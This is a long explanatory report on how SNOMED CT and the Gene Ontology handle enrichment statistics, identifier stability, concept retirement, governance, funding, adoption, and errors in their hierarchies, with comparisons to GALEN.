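Suppose that an organism has *N* = 20,000 genes and that *K* = 200 of them carry the term "DNA repair", counting those that get it by propagation. The biologist's list has *n* = 100 genes, and 6 of them carry the term. The number to expect by chance is:

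*n* × *K* / *N* = 100 × 200 / 20,000 = 1

Six is therefore six times the expected number. To see how often chance would do this, imagine drawing 100 genes at random from the 20,000, without putting any back. The probability of drawing exactly *i* genes with the term follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(X = *i*) = C(*K*, *i*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *i*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The top line counts the ways to choose *i* of the 200 genes with the term and fill the rest of the list from the other 19,800. The bottom line counts all possible lists of 100. Adding up the probabilities for 6, 7, 8 and so on gives:

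P(X ≥ 6) ≈ 0.00051, or about 1 in 2,000

This looks convincing for a single term, but the software usually tests thousands. If it tests 5,000 terms, chance alone could produce two or three results this strong. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Six genes are not enough to pass the new threshold of 0.00001, but eight would be.

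Bonferroni is strict, especially for GO, because a term and its parent share many genes, so their tests are far from independent. A common alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false results among those reported. With 5,000 tests and a limit of 5%, "DNA repair" would pass if at least 51 terms, including itself, had a probability of 0.00051 or lower. The same six genes can therefore count as a finding in one experiment and not in another, depending on how many other terms have low probabilities.

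The choice of background matters just as much. If the experiment could detect only 10,000 genes, including all 200 with the term, the expected number is 2 and the probability rises roughly thirtyfold, to about 0.015. The Gene Ontology project therefore asks researchers to report the background they used, along with the software, the statistical method, any correction and the release dates of the ontology and annotations. The release date matters because a change in the annotations changes *K*. As a rough guide, the project also warns that enrichment is hard to observe with fewer than 150 genes when the experiment covers about 25,000 transcripts (RNA copies of genes), so a list of 100 is somewhat short.

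Users often complain that an analysis returns many terms with nearly the same meaning. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports that using only PAN-GO's reviewed annotations greatly reduces the number of enriched terms while still finding the biologically relevant ones. Some groups now ask language models to interpret gene lists instead, but the consortium still recommends the established statistical methods because the models' output is hard to evaluate.

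### Why the consortium leaves out deep-learning predictions

Deep learning could help annotate the genes that PAN-GO can't. Protein language models, which learn patterns from very large numbers of protein sequences, can predict functions for a protein with no well-studied relatives. Several papers claim high accuracy for such methods.

The consortium does not accept these predictions because it considers them too imprecise. It works with CAFA, a recurring competition that evaluates methods for predicting protein function. The most recent round had a record number of participants, many of whom submitted deep-learning tools, but *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports that the predictions still fell short of the precision that GO annotations need. Curators who closely examined the output of methods claimed to be highly accurate also found a lot of room for improvement.

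GO already contains millions of electronic annotations that nobody has checked one by one, but a curator who finds a bad one from InterPro can trace it to a line in a table. Correcting that line corrects the annotations of every protein it affected. A neural network's prediction usually has no such line. GO does accept some machine learning. ARBA, one of the sources it added in 2026, automatically learns explicit rules from curated UniProt entries, and a person can read those rules. The consortium's stated objection is to the precision of current neural network predictions, so a better method could overcome it.

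Adding the output of prediction methods to GO would also risk circularity. Many of these methods are trained on GO's annotations, so later methods could be trained on earlier methods' predictions unless their developers used evidence codes to filter those out.

The consortium is more open to using AI where a curator reviews the result. GO and several other ontologies took part in a test in which a language model drafted new terms. Some of its definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. The consortium has since deployed an AI agent that helps editors research and create terms, and was still evaluating it in late 2025. The agent runs its changes through validation software, which can catch a faulty link or a contradiction but not a well-formed definition that is biologically wrong.

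## How do entries keep their meaning while the ontology changes?

A hospital that recorded a patient's appendicitis in 2005 may have stored it as the SNOMED CT code 74400008, and nobody will reopen that record each time editors revise the terminology. GO annotations also refer to terms by identifier. Editors therefore need ways to correct and extend an ontology without changing the meaning of existing records and annotations.

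### Cimino's rules

James Cimino, a medical informatics researcher then at Columbia University, published an influential list of twelve requirements for medical vocabularies in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998). About half of them concern change.

Concept permanence matters most for old records. An editor may rename a concept or mark it inactive, but may not delete it or change its meaning, even if doctors no longer use it. For example, Cimino would let an editor rename "pacemaker" as "implantable pacemaker" when adding a separate concept for percutaneous pacemakers, which work through the skin. But he would not let "non-A-non-B hepatitis" become "hepatitis C", because a patient who got the first diagnosis in 1980 did not necessarily have hepatitis C.

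Identifiers should also carry no meaning. Many older schemes built the hierarchy into the code, so that 1280 came under 1200, which came under 1000. This makes searching easy, because every code that starts with 12 belongs to the same family. But each level has room for only ten entries, and an editer who finds that 1280 belongs elsewhere can't move it without changing the code that existing records use. Such a code also can't show that an entry has two parents, as the flatfoot operation does.

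Cimino also rejected catch-all entries labelled "not elsewhere classified", because their meaning depends on what else the vocabulary contains. If someone adds an entry for a newly described pneumonia, a catch-all for other pneumonias becomes narrower, even though nobody has edited it.

A growing vocabulary will also acquire new ways to record the same thing. One year, a doctor has to combine "Pneumonia" with "Left Lower Lobe", and the next year a single concept covers both. Cimino accepted that this would happen and proposed defining the new concept formally, so that a program can detect that the two records are equivalent.

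SNOMED CT's editorial guide uses Cimino's requirements as headings. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* is as strict as Cimino about permanence, requiring that a code's meaning never change once assigned.

### What is in a SNOMED CT identifier

The digits of a SNOMED CT identifier show what kind of item it identifies and who issued it, but nothing about its meaning. SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* describes a short format, for items that SNOMED International created, and a long format for items that began in an extension, a set of additions that another authorized organization maintains. "Acute angle closure", an eye disorder, has a long identifier:

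| Concept | Identifier | Item number | Namespace | Partition | Check digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 74400008 | 74400 | None | 00 | 8 |
| Acute angle closure | 1111451000000106 | 111145 | 1000000 | 10 | 6 |

The namespace stops two organizations from issuing the same identifier. The partition shows the identifier's format and whether it identifies a concept, a description or a relationship. SNOMED International usually issues item numbers in the order it adds items, so concepts with neighbouring numbers may be unrelated.

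The check digit guards against typing and copying errors. A program starts with a running value of 0 and reads the identifier from right to left. It replaces each digit with another that depends on the digit's position, and then looks up the result and the running value in a ten-by-ten table to get the next running value. The identifier passes if the final value is 0. Appendicitis passes:

| Position from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
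|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Replacement | 8 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Running value | 8 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

If someone swaps the first two digits and types 47400008, the final value is 3 and the program rejects the number. An ordinary sum of the digits would miss the swap because it doesn't depend on their order.

According to SNOMED International's *Check digit computation*, this method, which J. Verhoeff published in 1969, catches every single-digit error and every swap of two neighbouring digits. It misses 2% to 3% of the errors people typically make, mostly missing or extra digits, while the check on credit card numbers misses 4% to 5%. But passing the check doesn't show that SNOMED CT ever issued the number, and about one random number in ten would pass.

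GO's identifiers are simpler. GO:0003700 is a prefix and seven digits, with no check digit.

### Retirement and dated releases

Editors of SNOMED CT retire concepts instead of deleting them. They mark the concept inactive, choose a reason from a fixed list and, where possible, add a pointer to one or more active concepts. The main combinations in SNOMED International's *Changes to Components* are:

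| Reason for retirement | Pointer | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of another concept | Same as | Exactly one |
| Error in the name that could affect its meaning | Replaced by | Exactly one |
| Ambiguous | Possibly equivalent to | One or more |
| Outdated | Replaced by, or possibly replaced by | None, one or several |
| Meaning unknown | None | None |

The type of pointer determines how much a record system can do on its own. A program can safely move records from a duplicate concept to the one it duplicates, but someone who knows the patient has to decide what an ambiguous entry meant. "Replaced by" needs some care, because the replacement for an outdated concept may be more general than the original. A more general concept is good enough for counting past patients, but a program that overwrote their notes with it would lose detail.

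GO's editors also keep withdrawn terms on record and tag each with its direct replacement, if there is one. Until 2022 they sometimes merged two terms, but they now withdraw one and point to the other.

These rules preserve a record of what editors did, but they don't prevent indecision. In *Would SNOMED CT benefit from Realism-Based Ontology Evolution?*, Ceusters, Spackman and Smith traced a concept for a 200 mg capsule of saquinavir, an HIV drug. Editors retired it as a duplicate in January 2003, revived it in January 2004, retired it again in July 2004, revived it in January 2005 and retired it a third time in July 2005. None of these changes reflected the drug entering or leaving the market, or new knowledge about it. This was an extreme case, as the concept was modified eight times and most were modified only once or twice. Still, a hospital that followed each release would have changed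 how it coded the capsule five times in two and a half years.

Both projects also issue dated releases, so users can say which version they worked with. SNOMED CT's international edition came out every six months in its early years and now comes out monthly. GO keeps old releases on its own site and at Zenodo, a public research archive, where each has a permanent identifier. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* in one place misprints the date of its 2022 baseline release as 2025, but a reader can still find the right files from the link and identifier printed beside the date.

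### How much has changed

GO's editors withdrew about a tenth of its terms in less than three years, at very different rates in its three parts:

| Aspect | November 2022 | Added | Withdrawn | July 2025 | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular function | 11,279 | 359 | 1,483 | 10,155 | 13% |
| Cellular component | 4,039 | 103 | 90 | 4,052 | 2% |
| Biological process | 27,993 | 306 | 2,600 | 25,699 | 9% |
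| All terms | 43,311 | 768 | 4,173 | 39,906 | 10% |

The 2022 figures are calculated from the others. GO's cellular component branch, which lists physical locations and structures, grew slightly, while editors withdrew more than 4,000 terms from the molecular function and biological process branches. They withdrew more than 1,000 of those terms when they aligned GO's enzyme terms with two outside catalogues of enzymes and reactions.

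According to the consortium, GO grew from the bottom up for many years. When a curator annotating an experiment couldn't find a suitable term, they asked for one, and the editors added it. These requests are becoming rarer because the consortium considers the ontology reasonably complete in most areas of biology. Over the past five years, the consortium has put more effort into reviewing whole branches from the top down with specialists in each field. The editors withdraw terms that are redundant, complicate the structure, or have few or inconsistent annotations.

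Withdrawing a term takes less time than dealing with its annotations. GO used to have terms such as "methylated histone binding", for proteins that attach to chemically marked histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. Editors replaced these with more specific terms, which distinguish enzymes that add the marks ("writers") or remove them ("erasers") from proteins that recognize them ("readers"). The old terms didn't show which of these a protein was, so a program couldn't just swap the old identifiers for new ones, and curators had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand.

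SNOMED CT has also changed a lot. Ceusters and his co-authors counted 48,075 added concepts and 21,691 retirements over the ten releases from July 2002 to January 2007. By the last two of those releases, the pace had fallen to 5,141 additions and 2,483 retirements a year. Between January 2012 and July 2025, SNOMED CT gained a net average of about 5,900 active concepts a year.

SNOMED International's recent release notes describe editing projects but don't give overall totals. Their best guide to the rate of change is the map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The map covers findings, events and some related concepts. It gained 109 concepts and lost 68 in January 2026 (SNOMED International, *SNOMED CT January 2026 International Edition*, 2026), and it gained 395 and lost 29 in April (SNOMED International, *SNOMED CT April 2026 International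 Edition*, 2026). If those two months were typical, this part of the terminology would have roughly 3,000 additions and 600 retirements a year, but they differ so much that the estimate is very rough. It also leaves out procedures, where editors retired about 80 concepts in April alone because their names began with "Attention to", a pattern editorial policy doesn't allow.

### How definitions change under a fixed identifier

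A concept's meaning in SNOMED CT is permanent, and editors take that meaning from its fully specified name. They give less weight to the concept's attributes because most users never see them. An editor can therefore rewrite a definition and keep the identifier, as long as the name still means the same thing.

Editors can often change an entry's definition without harm. Cirrhosis involves both scarring of the liver (chronic fibrosis) and the growth of nodules, and until January 2026 the definitions of about 60 cirrhosis disorders listed these as two separate morphologies. Editors then replaced the two in those definitions with a single new morphology called "Cirrhosis". They made it a kind of both, so a classifier can still derive that a cirrhosis disorder involves chronic fibrosis.

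A correction in the same release affects old records more. The name of the concept "Angiography using contrast" covers imaging of any blood vessel, but its definition restricted it to arteries, and "Arteriography" was one of its synonyms. Editors widened the definition to match the name, withdrew the synonym and created a new concept for arteries. But if a doctor picked "Arteriography" from a list before the change, the patient's record still contains the old identifier, which now means angiography of any vessel. A search for arterial imaging will miss that patient unless the record system also stored the wording the doctor chose.

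Editing one concept can also change the position of others in the hierarchy, even if nobody edits them directly. When editors gave the value "Impaired" the additional parent "Abnormal" in January, findings about impaired function gained parents about abnormal function.

Some biomedical resources don't guarantee that an entry's meaning will stay the same. OMIM, a catalogue of human genetic disorders, keeps its identifiers but may revise what they refer to. *Disease Ontology*, a paper on standardizing disease annotations across species, gives the example of entry 168600, which changed from "Parkinson Disease" to "Parkinson Disease, Late-Onset". If a database had linked a mouse model to that entry, the link would now appear more specific than the database's curators intended.

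### What the changes cost users

For biologists, the main drawback is that the same experimental data can yield different results with a later release. In the enrichment example, the probability of finding six "DNA repair" genes on the list by chance was about 1 in 2,000. If a later release raised the number of genes annotated with the term from 200 to 400, and none of the added genes were on the list, the probability would rise to about 1 in 65.

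*Assessing identity, redundancy and confounds in Gene Ontology annotations over time* (Gillis and Pavlidis, 2013) measured annotation drift by checking whether a gene's annotations in one release were more similar to the same gene's annotations in a later release than to any other gene's. Between monthly releases, 3% of genes failed this test, and after two years 20% did. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology and its annotations* (Tomczak et al., 2018) examined the effect on conclusions by running enrichment analyses on gene lists from 104 disease analyses, using GO versions from across a decade. It found low consistency between the early and recent results.

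Some of this change is improvement, since later annotations rest on more experiments. Tomczak and colleagues advise researchers to repeat old analyses with the current version. GO also asks authors to cite the release they used so that readers can reproduce the original result, even if it no longer holds.

In medicine, retired concepts remain in patients' records, so researchers have to search for them. Elkheder, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and colleagues (2022), in *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT*, searched British general-practice records for 500,000 patients. A search for "Asthma" and its descendants in the current hierarchy would miss any patient whose record contained only a retired asthma concept. The researchers therefore added inactive concepts to every list, using a British table that records each one's former place in the hierarchy.

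Replacing a whole terminology is harder. British general practices had used the older Read codes since 1985, and the same researchers tested how well lists of Read codes for 276 diseases carried over to SNOMED CT. For 257 of them, they found a single SNOMED CT concept that, with its descendants, could represent the disease. They compared the patients each version selected using the F1 score, which combines the share of selected patients who are correct with the share of correct patients who are selected. Only 135 of the diseases scored above 0.9, although asthma, diabetes and heart failure, which the researchers had worked on individually, all scored above 0.93.

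Changes to the file format can cause problems for software even if no meaning changes. In 2026, SNOMED International raised the maximum length of a description from 255 characters to 4,096, and warned in advance that this could disrupt programs with the old limit built in.

### Why a slow-moving domain helps

Most retirements in SNOMED CT's early years had little to do with medical progress. Of the 64,838 concepts inactive in the January 2007 release, editors had retired 40,018 as duplicates and 14,694 as ambiguous, but only 1,199 as outdated. Merging two terminologies had produced many of the duplicates, and 6,832 retirements had no stated reason, so the figures probably exaggerate how much of the work was tidying. Ceusters and colleagues note that "outdated" can mean either that the world changed or that scientists understood it better. For example, editors replaced the entry for *Ehrlichia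 risticii* with one for *Neorickettsia risticii* because biologists had reclassified the bacterium, not because it had changed.

The identifiers of SNOMED CT and GO are therefore very stable and their definitions less so, but most of the things they describe change more slowly than editors revise the definitions. Appendicitis is the same disease it was in 1965, so editors can keep correcting the definition to match the disease. A company could also give "tidy inbox" a permanent identifier, but its editors would have no fixed idea of tidiness to match, since even one user's idea of it could change with a new job.

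## Who decides what goes in, who pays, and who uses the result?

Anyone can propose a change to SNOMED CT or GO, but only a small group of paid editors in each project can make one. They settle most requests by applying written policy. Bigger choices, such as which branch to rework next, depend more on who funds the project and who uses it.

### A request to SNOMED CT

Suppose a doctor in Ohio can't find a SNOMED CT code for a rare reaction to a new drug. Requests for new codes from a member country normally go through its national release centre, which in the United States is the National Library of Medicine (NLM). The doctor submits the name she wants with a definition and some references, and NLM staff check whether SNOMED CT already has the concept under another name.

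If it doesn't, NLM can refuse the request, add the concept to the American extension, or pass it on to SNOMED International for the international edition. A concept that makes sense only under American insurance rules, for example, belongs in the extension.

At SNOMED International, an author drafts the concept and runs the classifier to see where it falls in the hierarchy, and a second editor reviews the result before release. The editorial guide sets three basic tests: an ordinary clinician must be able to understand the concept, different people must be able to apply it to the same cases, and it must have a practical use. "Tidy inbox" would fail the second test. Editors can also refuse names that follow a pattern the guide rules out, like the "Attention to" procedures they retired in April 2026.

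If the editors refuse, the doctor's hospital can still apply for its own namespace and create the concept itself, although other hospitals' systems won't recognize the code unless they load the same extension. The editors can be fairly strict because people whose requests are refused can still record what they want.

Even an accepted concept may take months to reach users. The international edition comes out monthly, but the American edition comes out only in March and September. According to NLM's *SNOMED CT United States Edition* (2026), the September 2026 edition added 286 American concepts and is based on the July international edition, so a concept that first appeared internationally in August will reach users of the American edition in March 2027.

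Member countries have more influence than individual doctors. SNOMED International's *Members* puts the number of members at 54, up from nine at the founding in 2007. Each is a government agency or a government-endorsed body. Their representatives sit in a General Assembly, which approves the budget, strategy and annual work plan. A separate Management Board is legally responsible for the organization.

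A member can get a whole subject added. SNOMED International's *2023 annual report* describes how the organization worked with its Australian members to quickly add climate-related content, so that clinicians could record the effects of natural disasters. The organization also surveyed members about social care, and 18 answered. Outside bodies can also get a subject added if they bring enough material. The French medical research institute Inserm helped add rare diseases to the international edition and checked a map covering 7,025 terms.

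### A request to GO

A GO curator who needs a new term opens a ticket in a public issue tracker, where an editor may suggest an existing term, ask for more evidence, or write a definition and add the new term. Anyone can read the discussion and join in.

GO's editors can refuse a term that falls outside the ontology's scope. The reasons they give for withdrawing old terms presumably also count against new ones. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* lists these common ones:

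| Reason for withdrawal | Example |
|---|---|
| It describes what happened when researchers disturbed a gene | Negative regulation of necrotic cell death |
| It calls one molecule's activity a biological process | Histone H2A acetylation |
| A causal model (GO-CAM) can now express the combination | Histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus |
| It describes a step within a reaction, or the reaction's mechanism | Formation of peptidyl-cystine persulfide by sulphur transfer from free cysteine |
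| Its chemical is too specific for known enzymes or has no role in living things | 4,4′-diapophytoene desaturase (4,4′-diapolycopene-forming) |

Several of these terms describe something real, such as enzymes acetylating histones, but the editors object that a single chemical change is a molecular function, not a biological process. They withdrew "DNA methylation on cytosine" for the same reason, since GO already had a molecular function term for the enzyme's activity. Many of the affected genes then got a more informative annotation that names how methylation helps pack DNA tightly and keep it inactive.

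The choice of experts can affect which species GO describes best. GO's editors reviewed the branch for the extracellular matrix, the scaffold of proteins and sugars that holds cells together, with the Matrisome Project, whose researchers catalogue the genes involved. Together they added terms for the matrix's finer structures and reviewed every annotation for collagens. Every multicellular organism has a matrix, but they began with mammals, so the new terms will need further work to fit other species.

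The editors don't control most annotations, which are the responsibility of the member databases. An editor who reorganizes a branch therefore creates work for other people, as when curators had to review 2,000 histone annotations. GO has no assembly of paying governments, so its editors answer mainly to the curators whose help they need.

### What SNOMED CT costs

SNOMED International's income fell from $14.1 million in 2022 to $13.2 million in 2023, and it ended 2023 with a deficit of about $470,000 after tax. Endole's *International Health Terminology Standards Development Organisation*, a page of company data under the organization's legal name, gives a 2024 turnover of £9.83 million, or roughly $12.5 million. That was 5% less than in 2023, measured in pounds.

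The organization grew from ten people to more than twenty in 2012 so that it could produce the July 2013 international edition entirely by itself, according to IHTSDO's *2012 Annual Activity Report*. In 2024 it had 49 employees. It ended that year with £11.16 million in cash, more than a year's income, so it could keep operating for some time if a large member left.

Members' fees follow gross national income, as the World Bank measures it. A new member also pays a joining fee equal to one year's membership, so SNOMED International's *2025 Membership Joining Fee*, a price list for countries that might join, indicates what each would pay annually:

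| Country | Fee for one year |
|---|---|
| Tuvalu | $16 |
| Uganda | $7,946 |
| Brazil | $321,967 |
| Japan | $975,491 |
| China | $2,538,817 |

If China joined, its annual fee would equal about a fifth of SNOMED International's present income. Most other potential members would add very little, and new members don't guarantee higher income. Six countries, including France and Indonesia, joined in 2023, and income still fell.

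The 2023 income comes to about $35 for each of the roughly 375,000 active concepts. This excludes what members spend on translations and extensions, and what hospitals spend on adding SNOMED CT to their record systems. The total is small for something that dozens of health systems share, but governments still have to justify their part of it. SNOMED International's *Articulating Stakeholder Value* (2021) describes officials with tight budgets looking for evidence that the investment pays off.

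### What GO costs

GO has no single budget of this kind. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has long supported the core project, including its editors and software. But curators paid through grants to other databases, such as those for yeast, mice and fruit flies, do much of the work of reading papers.

Karp (2016), in *How much does curation cost?*, calculated that EcoCyc, a database on the bacterium *E. coli*, spent $219 per article on curation over five years. That was 6% to 15% of the open-access fee for a biomedical article. Karp also estimated that it was 0.088% of the cost of the research behind the article, which implies about $250,000 of research per article.

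Karp leads EcoCyc and was responding to US National Institutes of Health officials who had expressed concern about the cost of curation, so he had an interest in showing that the cost was low. But even if his figure were ten times too low, curating the results would still cost less than 1% of what it cost to obtain them.

GO's curators took new annotations from about 15,000 papers in three years. At EcoCyc's rate, the estimated cost is:

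15,000 × $219 ≈ $3.3 million, or about $1.1 million a year

Prices in the United States have risen by about a third since 2016, which would bring the three-year total to roughly $4.4 million. At the original rate, all 185,000 papers behind GO's experimental annotations would have cost about $40 million, a fifth of Liu's estimate for Cyc. These figures may be too high because EcoCyc's curators record more from a paper than GO annotations, or too low because papers on animals may take longer to read than papers on a bacterium. The figures also leave out the cost of the editors, the software and the review of evolutionary trees.

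Volunteers have not been a good substitute for paid curators. EcoCyc asked researchers to check the entries it had curated from their articles, but so few replied that it stopped asking. EcoliWiki, which invited *E. coli* researchers to add information, averaged 46 contributors a year between 2007 and 2010 and fewer after that, even though its director persistently promoted it at conferences. A biologist who corrects a database entry helps others in the field but gets little credit.

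Paid curation needs steady funding. In 2016, BioCyc, the database collection that includes EcoCyc, started charging for subscriptions. In its announcement, BioCyc (2016) pointed out that the tuberculosis bacterium still had no comprehensive curated database, eighteen years after scientists sequenced its genome. Subscriptions can pay for curators, but they also exclude some potential users.

GO's dispersed funding exposes it to decisions unrelated to GO. In May 2025, during a dispute with Harvard University, the US government terminated many of the university's research grants, including one that supported FlyBase. FlyBase then appealed to its users for money. The annotations its curators had already made remained in GO, but someone still has to read new fruit fly papers. Dispersed funding also offers some protection, since yeast and mouse curators have other grants.

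### Why people use SNOMED CT and GO

Several governments first made SNOMED CT free to use and then required it. In 2003 the US government agreed to pay the College of American Pathologists $32.4 million over five years so that anyone in the country could use it for free. A 2009 law then offered doctors and hospitals money to adopt electronic records if they met conditions known as Meaningful Use. From the second stage, approved record systems had to be able to store a patient's problem list, the list of current conditions, in SNOMED CT. Doctors who wanted the payments therefore needed a system that supported it, even if they disliked its definitions.

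Because of these rules, adoption figures are weak evidence of quality. SNOMED International claimed in its 2023 report that a third of the world's population uses SNOMED CT. That figure presumably counts everyone in member countries, including many whose doctors keep notes on paper.

Doctors who use SNOMED CT use a small part of it most of the time. NLM researchers Fung, McDonald and Srinivasan collected the problem-list terms of six large American healthcare institutions, which together covered 14 million patients. They reported in 2010 that, on average, 21% of an institution's terms accounted for 95% of its term usage. NLM used this work to publish the CORE problem list subset, which contains roughly 6,000 concepts, less than 2% of SNOMED CT.

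The other 98% may still be useful. Much of it covers things that don't belong on a problem list, such as procedures, organisms and body parts. The institutions' lists also had an average overlap of only 21% between any two of them. A heart hospital and a children's hospital need different rare concepts, and a shared terminology has to include both sets.

Many users need only the results of SNOMED CT's logic. NLM provides a table of every concept's ancestors, so a hospital doesn't need to run a classifier. NLM also maps more than 142,000 concepts to ICD-10-CM, the classification that American hospitals use for billing. Chang and Mostafa reviewed 622 papers on SNOMED CT from 2013 to 2020 and found that practical uses had grown substantially, but they still called for research into whether the terminology improves patient care. Published papers are a poor guide to everyday practice, because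 a hospital that just stores the codes has little reason to write about it.

No law requires biologists to use GO, but they encounter it in software such as Seurat, a popular program for analysing single cells, and it has become the standard resource for enrichment analysis. Medical researchers also use it to rank the genes that might be causing a patient's disease. Government policy is starting to create demand too. The US government has asked companies that make DNA to order to screen for sequences that could make a microbe dangerous, and GO's revised terms for how microbes interfere with their hosts can help them do this.

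GO's users also often want less than the whole ontology. The project publishes condensed versions for particular groups of organisms, such as plants, insects and bacteria, and databases use them to summarize a gene's functions in one line.

### Why GO succeeded, and why GALEN didn't become the standard

In *A short study on the success of the Gene Ontology* (2004), Bada and colleagues observed that most ontologies never find users beyond the group that built them, and credited GO's wider use to seven characteristics. Several of the paper's authors had helped build GO, so they knew the project well but were not neutral about it.

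One way to test their explanation is to apply it to GALEN, a medical ontology that European researchers started in the early 1990s. Bada and colleagues wrote only about GO, so the other two columns here are rough judgements:

| Characteristic | GO | SNOMED CT | GALEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community involvement | Yes, through curators | Yes, mainly through member countries | Partly, through research partners |
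| Clear goals | Yes | Yes | Yes, but very broad |
| Limited scope | Yes | No | No |
| Simple, intuitive structure | Yes | Partly | No |
| Continuous evolution | Yes | Yes | Dependent on research grants |
| Active curation | Yes | Yes | Dependent on research grants |
| Early use | Yes | Yes, inherited from its predecessors | Limited |

GALEN was logically more ambitious than SNOMED CT. Its designers built it around post-coordination from the start. They also wanted it to accept everything that was medically sensible to say and reject everything else. Rector and Rogers's account of the project, *Ontological & Practical Issues in using a Description Logic to Represent Medical Concepts* (2005), explains why that aim failed.

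To reject nonsense, the GALEN team wrote rules called sanctions that specified which combinations were allowed. The rules took a long time to write. More fundamentally, patients vary so much that any strict rule eventually excluded something a doctor had good reason to record. The team settled for rejecting most of the obvious nonsense. Anyone who writes rules for tidying inboxes would have the same problem.

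Precise definitions also had unexpected consequences. The team considered defining a heart valve as any valve in the heart, but that would have included the foramen ovale, an opening that lets blood bypass the lungs before birth. The team decided to leave most named body parts without full definitions.

GALEN's team found a useful way to settle arguments about words. Specialists disagreed over whether "neoplasm" should mean any new growth or only a malignant one, but everyone agreed that both ideas should have an entry, so the team created both and treated the names as a separate question. This works when each side can have the entry it wants, but that is harder to arrange when people disagree about what an agent should do with the same message.

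Rector and Rogers acknowledge that the finished GALEN model was too complex for clinical authors, so the project built simpler notations on top of it. They compare the model to assembly language, the low-level code that programmers rarely see. French officials drew on GALEN for their national classification of surgical procedures, and a British project used it for drugs. But by 2005 SNOMED CT was widely available in the United States and Britain through national licences, and GALEN had no comparable backing.

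GALEN's complexity may have put governments off, but SNOMED CT also inherited many codes and users from the terminologies it merged. That alone was a good reason for a government to choose it if it wanted something to install straight away. Once some hospitals and software companies have adopted a terminology, others gain more by using the same one than by using a better one that nobody else can read. This could have kept GALEN out even if its logic had been easy to use.

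Three projects are too few to show which of seven characteristics mattered, especially when most of the characteristics occur together. The comparison also leaves out the many ontologies that disappeared. Some of those may have had clear goals, a simple structure and active curators too, and testing Bada and colleagues' explanation fairly would require looking for them.

A single case can still refute a claim that something is always necessary or always enough. GO spread as a plain hierarchy with very little formal logic, so strong logic isn't necessary. Nor is it enough, since GALEN had it and did not become the standard. Limited scope isn't necessary either, because SNOMED CT covers most of medicine. Cyc spent some $200 million without reaching its goal, so a company that spent as much on task specifications could not rely on funding alone to succeed.

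## How many errors do the ontologies contain, and what harm do they do?

SNOMED CT and GO almost certainly contain thousands of errors each, but nobody has a reliable overall rate for either. Auditors of SNOMED CT have mostly looked where they expected to find errors, and the two main estimates for GO differ about tenfold.

### The foot in the pelvis

Rector, Brandt and Schneider needed SNOMED CT's hierarchy for two practical projects and checked whether it was good enough (*Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, 2011). They examined the CORE problem list subset, the concepts that American institutions use most. When a concept was in the wrong place, they traced the error to its source, changed the source in their own copy, and reran the classifier to confirm that this fixed the problem without causing others.

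The errors involved some of the most common diseases. SNOMED CT did not class myocardial infarction (a heart attack) as ischaemic heart disease, so a search for ischaemic heart disease would have missed patients whose records listed only "myocardial infarction". It also classed diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, presumably because the pancreas is there, and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen.

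The foot arteries probably got there because of SNOMED CT's structure concepts, such as "Kidney structure". SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model* explains that editors use these concepts as the sites of disorders because a disorder may not affect the entire organ. This works only if everything below a structure concept is part of that structure. Rector and colleagues listed vessel branches among the areas that needed systematic remodelling. An artery in the foot is a distant branch of one that runs through the pelvis. If an editor treats a branch as a part, the foot artery becomes a kind of pelvic structure, and the classifier then counts an injury to it as an injury of the pelvis.

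Héja, Surján and Varga had already complained in *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (2008) that SNOMED CT mixed is-a relations with part-of relations, and that this hindered formal reasoning.

A doctor who records an injured foot artery may never look far enough up the hierarchy to see the pelvis. Rector and colleagues argued that such errors still matter because software follows every link literally, however far it is from the original concept. They concluded that their applications could not use the hierarchies without significant changes. They also called their study preliminary and acknowledged that experts might not agree on every point.

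They wanted SNOMED CT to keep its description logic. Most of the errors were systematic, so correcting the cause of one usually fixed similar ones elsewhere. The study took less than three person-months, and they estimated that a small team could check the whole subset thoroughly in under two years. They also recommended keeping a test for every error found and rerunning all the tests before each release, as is done in software engineering.

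The error in the title may be gone. Find-A-Code's page *Injury of plantar artery of foot* lists the injury under injuries of the foot and disorders of the lower limb. But the page shows only some of the paths to the root, so one through the pelvis could remain.

### Why the classifier lets errors through

The classifier only derives what follows from the definitions, and wrong definitions can be consistent with each other. *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance* (Wei and Bodenreider, 2010) shows this with two errors from the part of SNOMED CT that covers specimens.

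In the first, "Specimen obtained by amputation" should have been a kind of "Surgical excision sample". Both were fully defined, so the classifier could have derived the link. One definition referred to the procedure "Amputation" and the other to "Excision". Amputation is a kind of excision, but SNOMED CT listed the two side by side under "Surgical removal", so the classifier could not link the specimens. Wei and Bodenreider added the missing link between the procedures to their copy and reran the classifier, which then derived the link between the specimens.

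The second error was a duplicate. SNOMED CT had both "White blood cell sample" and "Leukocyte specimen", which mean the same thing. A classifier reports two concepts as equivalent if they have the same full definition, but an editor had left "Leukocyte specimen" primitive (not fully defined). The classifier therefore treated it as a narrower kind of white blood cell sample with some unstated extra feature. When Wei and Bodenreider marked it as fully defined, the classifier reported the two concepts as equivalent.

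Links can also be missing below a primitive concept. *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* gives the example of "Neoplasm of peripheral nerves of abdomen", which was primitive in the March 2020 US edition and lacked a link from a more specific tumour. By March 2021, editors had completed the definition and the missing link had appeared.

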